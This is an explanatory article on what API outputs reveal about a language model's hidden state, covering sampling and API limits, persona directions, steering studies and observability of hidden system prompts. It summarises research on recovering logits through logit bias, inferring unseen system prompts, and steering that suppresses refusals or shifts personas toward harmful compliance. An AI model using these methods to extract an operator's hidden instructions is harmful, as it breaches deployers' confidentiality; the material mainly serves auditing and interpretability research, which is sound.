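# Inferring a language model's hidden state from its API outputs

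## The path from hidden state to returned text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each word or word piece in a fixed list comes next. To build a reply, software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeatedly. To get from the text to the probabilities, the network computes long vectors of numbers, called its hidden state. These vectors encode what the network has extracted from the text so far, including the language, the subject and the persona, which is the character the model speaks as, either its default assistant or one that somebody has assigned.

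Users of commercial models do not see these vectors. They reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts text and returns text, sometimes with a few probabilities. Researchers call this black-box access. White-box access adds the internal vectors and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Inferring the hidden state from API outputs means reasoning backwards from those outputs to what the network computed. An auditor may want to know whether a reseller serves the model it advertises. A user may want to know what instructions an application has put ahead of the user's own, or which persona those instructions set up. The path from vector to text is the first limit on such inferences, because nearly every step discards information.

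### From context to scores

Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant on a rented model. The shop puts a system prompt before each customer's message. These instructions, which the customer does not see, give the assistant the name Ada. A customer asks the assistant its name.

The serving software joins the system prompt, the customer's message and formatting markers into one text, the context, and splits it into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can handle. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024 with downloadable weights, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Llama replaces each token of the context with a vector of 4,096 numbers.

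The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information to each position from the positions before it, and a second network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the end of the context, where the reply will start, reflects both the customer's question and the shop's instruction. The full hidden state consists of these vectors at every layer and every position, and the numbers in them are also called activations. For a context of 1,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B computes 32 × 1,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, activations at the layer outputs alone.

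Only one of these vectors feeds directly into the choice of the next token. This is the final hidden state, the last layer's vector at the current position. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, set out the arithmetic that follows. Call the final hidden state h. The model multiplies it by a fixed matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

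z = W h

The entries of z are the logits, one score per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 numbers go in and about 128,000 come out, yet the longer list contains nothing that the shorter one lacks, and attacks that work from token probabilities rely on this. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the choice on the most likely tokens, while a high T spreads it across more of them. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Some APIs report a token's probability as a logprob, which is the logarithm of pᵢ.

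For the customer's question, suppose the logits are 5 for "Ada", 3 for "Assistant" and 1 for "Max", with every other token too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, so converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level.

### From scores to the screen

Most serving software trims the list of tokens before drawing one. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order of likelihood until their probabilities add up to p, and drops the rest. Google Cloud's guide to generation settings, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, gives the example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A top-p of 0.5 leaves only A and B to choose from. In the shop's case, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "Ada" and "Assistant" but removes "Max", so the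 customer could not learn by sampling repeatedly that "Max" had any probability.

Other settings change the scores themselves. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces, describes penalties that make a token less likely if it has already appeared. It also describes a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the developer can add to any token's logit before sampling. When an application uses these settings, an outsider sees text sampled from the adjusted scores and may not know what the adjustments were.

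The software then picks a token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. It appends the token to the context and runs the model again from the first layer.

The text a user reads can differ a good deal from what the model generates. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary tokens before they answer, and special markers show where the reasoning and the answer begin. The provider can then send the two to different places or withhold the reasoning. OpenAI also lets developers name up to four strings at which generation stops, and leaves the stopping string out of the returned text. A developer can force the reply into a fixed data format, or have a separate moderation model score or block the output. By default, OpenAI adds random characters to the data packets of a streamed reply, because the packet sizes could otherwise help an eavesdropper. The developer's own program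 may also shorten or reformat the reply before the user sees it.

### What the steps discard

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, applies to this whole chain. If X influences Z only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Sampling, filtering and formatting can therefore each preserve or lose the information about the hidden state that reaches them, but they cannot add any. The same limit applies to any analysis of the reply. An analyst who also uses outside knowledge, such as a collection of typical system prompts, may guess much better, but the extra information comes from that knowledge.

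In Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's vector at one position has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at the common precision of 16 bits each. One token out of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, since 2 to the 17th power is 131,072. The vector therefore takes up nearly 4,000 times as many bits as the token can carry. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference in information, because the vector is a fixed function of the context and cannot hold more information than the context does.

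Tokens in real replies also rarely carry close to the maximum of seventeen bits. If an outsider can already predict the next token with 99 percent confidence, and only one other token is possible, then seeing it provides at most 0.08 bits of information on average. Much of an ordinary reply is about this predictable, such as the second half of a stock phrase or a closing bracket, and reveals almost nothing about the hidden state.

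A user can learn more about the hidden state than these figures suggest. A 200-token reply can carry up to 3,400 bits. Information in the hidden state that had no effect on the token at its own position can still affect a token fifty places later, because attention passes vectors from the inner layers to later positions. The user can also repeat a question to get better estimates of the same probabilities, or ask a new one to produce a new hidden state shaped partly by the same system prompt.

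The inequality applies only to the text, not to other information the API leaks. Ellis and colleagues also time how long an API takes to deliver its first token, which depends on the network's depth and size regardless of what the token is.

### Three things people call hidden state

The phrase "hidden state" covers three different objects in discussions of this subject, and an outsider lacks something different in each case.

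The simplest kind of hidden state is the set of activations that a model computes for a context the outsider knows in full. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "mental state" for the activations that result when a particular model processes a text. The window of tokens is also a state in the engineering sense, since it is all that the model carries from one step to the next, but it is only a copy of the text. If the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can run the model on the same context and read the activations directly, up to small rounding differences between machines. If the weights are closed, the outsider lacks the function that turns text into vectors. Sampled words are a poor substitute because, as Liu and colleagues point out, infinitely many internal states could have produced any given word.

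The second object is an unseen part of the context, such as the system prompt. A customer who knew that the shop used Llama 3.1 8B, and had a copy, still could not recompute Ada's activations without the system prompt. The customer could, however, guess the system prompt, run the copy on it and see whether the replies match. Text is much easier to infer than a vector of 4,096 numbers, because it is made of tokens from a finite list and has to make sense.

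The hidden part of a model's context is often a system prompt, but more recently it can also be reasoning that the API withholds. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, reasoning tokens take up space in the context and are billed, although the API does not show them. In the guide's sample usage data, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the developer can read only 162. Even a developer who wrote the entire prompt may therefore not know the full context behind the model's answer.

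The third object is a lasting property of the weights, such as a trait, a piece of knowledge or a persona acquired in training. An outsider doesn't have the weights, and would often also need a set from before that training for comparison. Even someone who has the weights cannot look up a trait among billions of numbers, and has to run the model and study what it does. But the property is present in every conversation, unlike a system prompt, which may soon be removed, so an outsider can gather evidence over thousands of unrelated questions.

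A persona can be present in the unseen context, the activations and the weights at once. The shop's instruction to be Ada is unseen context, and it produces some pattern in the activations while the model is answering. If the shop had instead trained the model to be Ada, the cause would be in the weights. The customer cannot tell from the reply "I'm Ada" whether the shop instructed the model or trained it.

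### Kinds of access

Each level of access lets the user see a different point on the path. The table lists the levels from most to least access and shows what each provides at a single position of a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Access | What the user gets at one position |
|---|---|
| Weights and full context | Every activation: 32 layer outputs of 4,096 numbers each |
| All logits | About 128,000 scores |
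| Top-k logprobs | The k likeliest tokens with a logprob for each; OpenAI's limit is 20 |
| The sampled token's logprob | One token and one number |
| Text only | One token, at most 17 bits |

A user can learn much more from the text and a single logprob than from the text alone. If the API returns only "Ada", the user knows that "Ada" was possible, but would have to repeat the query many times and count the results to estimate its probability. If the API also returns a logprob of −0.14, the user knows that the probability was about 0.87.

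Logit bias can let a user learn more than the API returns directly. Someone who sees only the top token's logprob can lower another token's score, measure how far the top token's logprob shifts, and calculate the other token's original probability. With enough requests, this recovers the whole list of logits. Ellis and colleagues report that two groups, Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al., built attacks using logit bias in 2024, and that providers then restricted the feature. The method of Ellis and colleagues uses only the sampled token's logprob and the response time, which they think current APIs still reveal.

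### What the main APIs allow in late 2026

Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers now expose only the logprob of the sampled token and no longer let users bias logits. According to the providers' documentation, the restrictions are more complicated than that, and for the strongest models they are stricter.

OpenAI still documents nearly all the relevant parameters, but it warns that support for each varies by model, particularly among reasoning models. Its reference for the Chat Completions interface lists logit bias, logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and a temperature between 0 and 2. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists an option to include logprobs in the newer Responses interface too. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from any request whose reasoning effort is anything other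 than "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, do not, so requests to those two can't use these three parameters at all.

A user of Astra therefore gets only text, sampled at a temperature that OpenAI has chosen. This is less than Ellis and colleagues assume when they call a single logprob "the minimal probabilistic information consistent with modern LLM APIs". The three models that do have the setting return logprobs only when reasoning is switched off, so their context contains no reasoning tokens. These logprobs reflect a hidden state at the start of the answer that will differ from the one the same model reaches after a thousand tokens of reasoning.

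Anthropic has also closed off the sampling controls. According to its migration guide as of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, as Claude Opus 4.7 already did. Callers therefore cannot select greedy decoding or raise the temperature to sample unlikely tokens more often.

Of the three interfaces, Google's is the most permissive as documented. Google Cloud documents temperature and top-p, and its sample code sets the temperature of Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0. The published request format also has fields for requesting logprobs and specifying how many to return. However, Google Cloud cautions that the available parameters differ between models, so a particular Gemini model may not return logprobs. The practical way to check is to send a request.

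A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, so the same request should return the same reply. Google Cloud makes a best effort at this but doesn't guarantee it, and notes that replies can vary slightly even at temperature 0. OpenAI describes its own seed parameter similarly and has marked it as deprecated. Getting two different replies to the same prompt is therefore not enough to show that the context or the model has changed.

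When APIs return readable reasoning, it is mostly in summary form. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models, but it returns a count of the reasoning tokens and, if the developer asks, a summary. Developers can also request the reasoning in encrypted form, which they can't read but can pass back on the next turn. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic omits the reasoning by default and sends a summary on request, and it lets developers turn reasoning off at all but the two highest effort levels. Summarizing is another processing step, so by the data processing inequality, a summary may reveal less about the hidden state than the full reasoning would, but it can't reveal more.

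Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can read its raw reasoning, logits and activations. For Chat Completions services built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends returning the raw reasoning unless the request excludes it.

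## What an identity looks like inside a model

An API user who tries to work out which persona is answering is trying to infer a pattern of activations that a researcher with white-box access could measure directly. This pattern, the latent identity representation, is the part of the hidden state that corresponds to the character the model has been told or trained to be. Some researchers look for it by comparing whole vectors to see whether two contexts put the model into similar states. Others find a direction that separates one kind of character from another and measure how far along it the model's state lies.

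### Distances, averages and directions

Cosine distance compares the directions in which two vectors point and ignores their lengths:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

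To compare two texts, a researcher has to reduce each text's many vectors to one. Mean pooling averages a layer's vectors over all positions. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector at the final position.

A direction in activation space is a vector that represents a contrast, such as cheerful replies against gloomy ones. The usual recipe is to average the activations for each kind of reply and subtract one average from the other. If v is a direction scaled to length 1, the dot product h · v gives the position of a hidden state h along it. This number is the projection of h onto v. Researchers can also add a multiple of v to the hidden state while the model is running:

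h′ = h + αv

This is called steering, and α sets its strength. If steering changes the replies, we know the direction has some influence on the text, which we couldn't learn by measuring distance or projection.

### One agent's identity document

In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) applied these tools to YAR, the author's own AI agent. YAR's identity document is 609 words long, mostly in Russian, and describes the agent's drives, memory and way of reasoning. Vasilenko compared it with seven handwritten paraphrases and with seven documents of similar length and layout for other agents, including a financial analyst, a legal adviser and a fitness coach. Llama 3.1 8B processed each document once, and Vasilenko mean-pooled the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24.

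At layer 24, the average cosine distance was 0.0070 (an angle of about 7 degrees) among the eight versions of YAR's document and 0.0221 (about 12 degrees) between those versions and the other agents' documents. Even the most distant pair of YAR versions was closer than the nearest pairing of a YAR version with another agent's document. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with open weights, showed a similar gap, with distances of 0.0027 and 0.0075.

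The layout of the documents explains little of this. Vasilenko wrote three more controls that kept YAR's section headings and command vocabulary but described an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach. At layer 24 of Llama, these controls were still 0.0182 from YAR, more than twice the distance among YAR's own versions.

Subject matter is harder to rule out. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) found that ordinary questions about one topic also cluster at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, even though they don't give the model an identity. A question about Gandalf and another about Mount Doom share almost no words, yet their vectors are close together and separate from those for questions about Star Wars. In Vasilenko's own check, seven paraphrases of the financial analyst's document also clustered, with an average distance of 0.0084 among themselves and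 0.0285 across agents. YAR's versions were slightly closer together than the analyst's, but YAR's document is also about four times as long.

The term "attractor" comes from dynamical systems, where it means a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. Chytas and Singh hypothesize that a model's layers pull related prompts towards a shared region in this way. Vasilenko claims only that the documents cluster and leaves open whether anything pulls them together.

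In another test, Vasilenko gave Llama a draft of the paper about YAR, without YAR's identity document. The distance from the average YAR state at layer 24 was 0.762 for a neutral prompt and 0.268 for the draft. An unrelated paper on protein folding reduced the distance to 0.347, a drop 84 percent as large. Most of the apparent movement towards YAR therefore came from giving the model a long scientific text of any kind.

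The clustering disappeared when Vasilenko used last-token pooling. At layer 8, the average distance was 0.234 among YAR's versions and 0.238 to the other agents, and there was no significant difference at later layers either. Cutting the documents to their first 512 or 256 tokens did not restore the clustering, although mean pooling still separated the agents in the shortened texts. Vasilenko concludes that the last token's vector mostly encodes what is likely to come next, while information about the agent is spread over many positions.

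This is discouraging for an API user, because the final hidden state that produces each token is also a vector at a single position. But Vasilenko measured this at the end of the document, before anyone had asked the agent a question. After a question such as "What is your name?", the next token depends on the identity, so the vector at that position may well carry more information about it.

#### The link to behaviour

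Vasilenko also tested whether the difference between agents affects what the model writes. Vasilenko subtracted the other agents' average vector from YAR's, then steered Llama by adding the resulting direction at layer 24 while it answered five questions, such as how it makes decisions. A keyword-based scheme gave each answer one point for each of five features, including references to past conversations and use of YAR's commands. The average score was 1.40 out of 5 with neither the document nor steering, 2.00 with the document in the system prompt, and 1.80 with steering at a strength of 5.

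Over all five questions, these averages amount to 7, 10 and 9 points out of a possible 25, so steering added two points in total. References to past conversations appeared in all five answers instead of three, which is by itself a gain of two points. At a strength of 10 the average score was back at 1.40, and at 20 it fell to 0.40 as the text became incoherent. Vasilenko calls the experiment exploratory. The scoring was also insensitive, because supplying the entire identity document added only three points.

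The evidence for clustering is stronger, though weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Vasilenko reports p-values below 10⁻²⁷ from a test that treats every distance as an independent observation, but all the distances come from the same 15 documents. There are only 6,435 ways to divide 15 documents into groups of eight and seven, so a test that shuffled whole documents between the groups could not give a p-value below about 0.00016. A p-value that low would still be good evidence that these particular documents differ.

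So far, Vasilenko's study shows that two small models process versions of YAR's document more similarly than documents about other agents, and that layout is not the main reason. It doesn't show that the resulting internal state lasts through a conversation or controls the replies. A small study by one independent author can support a claim this limited. Vasilenko registered the plan in advance and published the code, so others can repeat the work on agents that Vasilenko did not design.

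### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured activations while models were replying, which is closer to the situation an API user faces. They used three larger open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. A second model judged whether each reply was in character, and they discarded the replies that were not. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

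They did the same for replies in the model's default persona, the Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the resulting vector minus the average of the vectors for roles the model played fully. A high projection onto this axis means the model's state resembles its usual state as the Assistant.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed the same contrast without using the default persona as a reference point. In all three models, the first direction for the role vectors had roles like analyst or reviewer at one end and bard, ghost or trickster at the other. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 (1 would mean the same direction). Lu and colleagues then projected the default persona onto this direction and found it close to one extreme.

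The persona directions that Lu and colleagues found nevertheless accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations across a large sample of ordinary chat replies. They think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies. Two hidden states can therefore be far apart even when the persona is the same.

#### What moves a model along the axis

To see how a persona changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in exchanges of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Pressing a model to describe its own experience caused this drift, as did emotional disclosures from the user.

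The model's position on the axis depended most on the latest user message. Lu and colleagues turned each user message into an embedding, a vector that summarizes its meaning, and used it to predict the model's position in the next reply. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in that position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. An outsider who asks a model about its identity may therefore change the state they are trying to infer.

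#### How position relates to behaviour

Steering the models along the axis changes what they write. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a system prompt that made it a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with an assigned persona.

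The axis is less informative about any particular reply. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role, measured its position on the axis during a harmless first reply, and then asked a harmful question. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, explaining 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

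The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default persona but doesn't identify the new one. A shop assistant persona named Ada might remain very close to the Assistant end, because little has changed apart from the name.

Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a set value. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on their tests of general ability. In one conversation, a capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in inside information, but it refused to help with insider trading or suggested legal alternatives. A reader would have seen the same role in the text as before, even though the model's internal state and conduct had changed.

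None of the three models was a frontier system, and Lu and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off. *ContextEcho* (2026) extends the behavioural evidence to 23 frontier models from 10 organizations, using replies from long coding sessions. Some drifted strongly and others weakly. Such replies can reveal a change of persona, but not whether it corresponds to movement along an axis like the one in the open models.

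### Persona vectors

Chen et al. introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure and control individual traits, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula in the form most later work uses:

v = (average h over replies with the trait) − (average h over replies without it)

Here h is the activation at one layer, averaged over the tokens of a reply. Researchers get the two sets of replies by asking a model the same questions with instructions either to show the trait or to avoid it. They can then monitor the trait by projecting new activations onto v, or strengthen it by steering with v.

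A projection is useful for monitoring only if it rises and falls with the trait in the text. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested this for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B. They built an altruism vector from moral dilemmas, then had the model play six sharing or cooperation games. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the projection and the altruism score that another model gave the replies. Games with higher scores also had higher projections. But prompts that encouraged selfishness gave much the same projections as no prompt, so the vector may not measure selfishness well. The rating model had also helped select the examples that defined the vector, which could inflate the agreement between scores and projections.

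Steering changed the model's choices as well as its tone. In a game where it decided how much of $100 to give away, the average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. *PERSONA* (2026) found that scores on a personality questionnaire changed almost in proportion to the steering strength for every vector except "dependable".

Sun and Zhang's result for forgiveness was less straightforward. As they increased the steering, the rating model scored the replies as more forgiving, but in several games the choices became less forgiving. In a game that followed a betrayal, for example, the model generated text about rebuilding confidence but cautiously sent the other player only about $30. A user who inferred the hidden state from the tone of the replies would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who looked at the decisions.

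Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and found that many barely respond to steering because the model already shows them. For nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, both models scored high before steering, and the strongest steering added an average of only 3.8 and 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Steering had moved the activations by a known amount, but the effect was barely visible in the text.

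A model may have a trait even when researchers fail to find a vector for it. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for "evil" replies, it refused, so they had no examples to average into a vector. But a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model produced the trait in the original.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used persona vectors to predict a chatbot's character before it had said anything. They took the activation at the last token of a system prompt in Llama 3.2 3B and projected it onto vectors for traits such as empathy and toxicity. Their approach is compatible with Vasilenko's finding that last-token vectors did not separate agents by cosine distance. That distance depends on the whole vector, so a small component related to a trait could have almost no effect on it and still show up in a projection. Karny and colleagues checked their scores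 against the trait level the prompt asked for, not against later replies, so their test doesn't establish how well the scores predict behaviour.

A persona may also take up more than one direction. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) trained a probe, a classifier that reads activations, to detect whether a prompt contained a persona. They removed the direction the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until just before the probes fell to chance. On Llama 3 8B, doubling the combined directions for a persona that uses emojis raised the persona's score by 71 percent, against 30 percent for the usual single vector, though the single vector was better at suppressing refusals. A projection onto one vector may therefore miss part of a persona.

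### From different activations to different text

If a researcher finds different activations under two system prompts, one for Ada and one for another assistant, customers may still see no noticeable difference in the replies. But if the next-token probabilities differ while the weights and sampling settings are the same, the final hidden states must differ.

One reason is that later layers may not respond to the difference. Suppose a layer has two activations, and everything downstream depends only on their sum. The states (2, 5) and (3, 4) would then lead to identical text, even though their cosine distance is 0.034, larger than the 0.0221 Vasilenko measured between agents. Cosine distance treats all activations alike, but the rest of the network may depend heavily on some combinations of them and hardly at all on others.

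Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for steering in general. For small changes, the effect on the logits is approximately

Δz ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how each logit responds to a small change in each activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then steering with v + v₀ changes the logits exactly as v does under this approximation. The set of all such vectors v₀ is the null space of J. Whenever it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many internal changes have the same effect on the output.

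Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B are consistent with this. They added random vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, with each random vector at right angles to the steering vector. On average, this changed the trait scores of the generated text by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

These results are limited because the added vectors had a length of 1, and adding a short vector to a much longer one would change little in any case. The trait classifiers that produced the scores can also miss differences in wording. The proof relies on the linear approximation, so it doesn't rule out effects from larger changes.

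Text is an equally poor guide to which part of the hidden state has changed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B playing historical figures such as Darwin. Activation probes measured whether the model represented statements as true, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but false statements that the character would have believed moved up the scale by only 0.05.

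Sturgeon and colleagues also presented false claims to the model as its own statements, then questioned those claims. After more intensive character training, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time, and the probe readings rose by 0.12. A different model, fine-tuned so that it sometimes gave harmful answers, defended false claims 56 percent of the time, but its readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The two tests used different claims, so the comparison is rough, but similar behaviour under questioning accompanied quite different internal changes.

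For Ada, the researcher would therefore first need to measure both assistants' activations while they answer the same customer questions, since activations from reading two system prompts partly reflect the prompts' different words. The difference between the assistants should also be larger than the variation among paraphrases of Ada's own prompt. Vasilenko's design includes a baseline of this kind, but only for reading documents.

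The next step is to add the measured difference to the other assistant's hidden state. If this makes its replies more like Ada's, and adding random vectors of the same length does not, the difference probably affects the text. An increase in projection is not enough evidence, because adding a vector that already points partly along an axis automatically moves the state along that axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) makes this point and uses random features to estimate how much movement to expect from geometry alone. The researcher would also have to compare replies on questions chosen in advance, and score decisions as well as tone, because Sun and Zhang found that the two can move in opposite directions.

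Even this would not settle whether a model still represents a persona it has stopped using. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied agents that revert from an assigned persona and left that question open. If the model does still represent the persona, its hidden state could represent Ada while every reply comes from the default Assistant.

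## Which hidden states can be told apart from outputs

Two shops' assistants could give customers the same replies even though their hidden states differ. Engineers first asked whether more outputs would ever reveal such a difference when studying machines in general. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept of observability around 1960 to describe how well a system's outputs determine its internal state. Liu and colleagues applied the concept to language models in 2024.

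### Observability in a machine with two states

A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some finite period determine the state it started in. *Structure of LTI Systems II*, a set of university lecture slides, requires this to hold for every starting state. The definition assumes that the observer already knows the rules the system follows and needs to find only its state.

Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, describes reconstructibility as inferring the current state from outputs up to the current time. In systems that change in discrete steps, a state can be reconstructible without being observable, because different earlier states can lead to the same later state.

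Suppose a shop kiosk is in one of two states, and a customer can't see which. It responds to three inputs:

| Input | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| hello | Prints "Welcome", stays in 1 | Prints "Welcome", stays in 2 |
| reset | Prints "Done", stays in 1 | Prints "Done", moves to 1 |
| name | Prints "Ada", stays in 1 | Prints "Max", stays in 2 |

If the shop disables the "name" input, no sequence of the other two inputs reveals which state the kiosk started in. The indistinguishable set, meaning all the states that would have produced the same outputs, contains both states, so the kiosk is not observable. It is still reconstructible, because after a reset the customer knows it is in state 1. If the shop enables "name" again, using it once reveals the starting state, so the kiosk becomes observable.

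Whether two states can be told apart depends on which inputs an observer may try. *Quantum automata* follows Edward Moore, who studied automata in the 1950s, in calling two states indistinguishable only if every possible experiment has the same outcome for both.

### When the user can see the whole context

Liu and colleagues treat a language model as a system whose state is its window of c tokens. At each step the window drops its oldest token, shifts the others along by one place and adds the new token at the end:

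xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ₊₁(t) for i < c

x_c(t + 1) = π(φ(x(t)))

Here φ is the model, which turns the window into scores, and π is the rule that picks a token from the scores.

Their first theorem is that the last t entries of the window are reconstructible after t generated tokens, and the whole window is after c tokens. The proof uses only the shifting of the window. If the window holds four tokens and the model has just generated "your order has shipped", the window contains those four words (counting each word as one token), and the user has read all of them. The starting text has dropped out, and the user may never learn what it was. The customer who has reset the kiosk is in the same position. If the user wrote the starting text, or the output includes it, the system is also observable.

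Few conversations run long enough for the theorem to matter. Llama 3.1 8B has a context window of 131,072 tokens, and a chat application would normally keep its system prompt in the window instead of letting it slide out. The theorem also assumes that the user sees every token the model generates, which is false whenever a provider withholds reasoning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that only one sequence of mental states fits the text of a model with no hidden prompt. Computing those states, the model's activations, requires the weights as well as the text in the context window. For users of a closed model, the theorem shows that the activations have one definite value but gives no way to find it. Control theory usually assumes that the observer knows the system's equations, but users of a commercial API don't.

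The theorem also requires the model to feed back tokens that a user can read. Liu and colleagues prove that if the model instead feeds back vectors of arbitrary numbers, one can construct a model whose visible output stays the same whatever state it started in. They chose that model for the proof, so it shows only that such systems can exist.

### An unseen system prompt

To represent a hidden instruction, Liu and colleagues add a system prompt s in front of the window and hold it there, so that it never shifts out. The user knows their own prompt p and the reply u, but not s. The indistinguishable set is then

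I(u | p) = { y in R(p) : π(y) = u }

where y is a sequence of internal states, one for each generated token, and R(p) contains every sequence that some candidate system prompt would produce after the user's prompt p. The model is observable for that prompt if the set has only one member for every possible reply.

A user prompt can be scored by the size of the largest set of candidate system prompts that produce the same reply to it. If 35 of 100 candidates produce the same reply and the other 65 each produce a unique one, the score is 35. A user who gets the shared reply is left with 35 candidates, while a user who gets any other reply can identify the system prompt exactly.

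Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023). They combined 100 one-token system prompts with sentences from a collection of film reviews, and the models replied by greedy decoding for up to 100 tokens. The largest indistinguishable set contained about 35 percent of the internal trajectories on GPT-2 and about 20 percent on LLaMA-2-7B.

If all 100 system prompts are equally likely at first, identifying one takes 6.6 bits of information. The most common reply gives a GPT-2 user only about 1.5 bits and a LLaMA-2 user about 2.3. Reading on for a hundred tokens did not help, because greedy decoding produced the same hundred tokens for every prompt that led to that reply.

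Liu and colleagues also found that different system prompts almost always led to different internal trajectories. The hidden token affected the models' activations, but too weakly to change which output token was most likely.

The sets were also large when the system prompt was a vector that matched no word. Liu and colleagues made these vectors by averaging the embeddings of ten random tokens, and the largest set was about 70 percent for GPT-2 and 15 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. In another variant, the user knew the starting prompt, but the model kept a hidden memory of its recent scores, updated by one of 20 possible rules. The largest sets covered about 80 percent of the trajectories for GPT-2 and 30 percent for LLaMA-2-7B.

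#### An optimised question

The user's prompt strongly affected how well system prompts could be told apart. Liu and colleagues searched for the user prompt that would best separate 1,000 candidate system prompts on GPT-2. They used gradient descent to push apart the model's next-token probabilities under different system prompts. They could not optimise the replies directly because the top token changes in discrete jumps.

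The resulting prompt cut the largest indistinguishable set to about 1 percent of the 1,000 candidates. It did better than every handwritten prompt they tried but still did not make the model observable. They left open whether a better prompt could.

No API customer could have used this prompt, because it was a vector of continuous numbers rather than text, and finding it required the model's weights. The experiment is still encouraging for outsiders, since it implies that much of the ambiguity in the earlier results came from a poorly chosen prompt. How closely ordinary text can match this performance depends on choosing informative prompts.

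#### What one greedy reply leaves out

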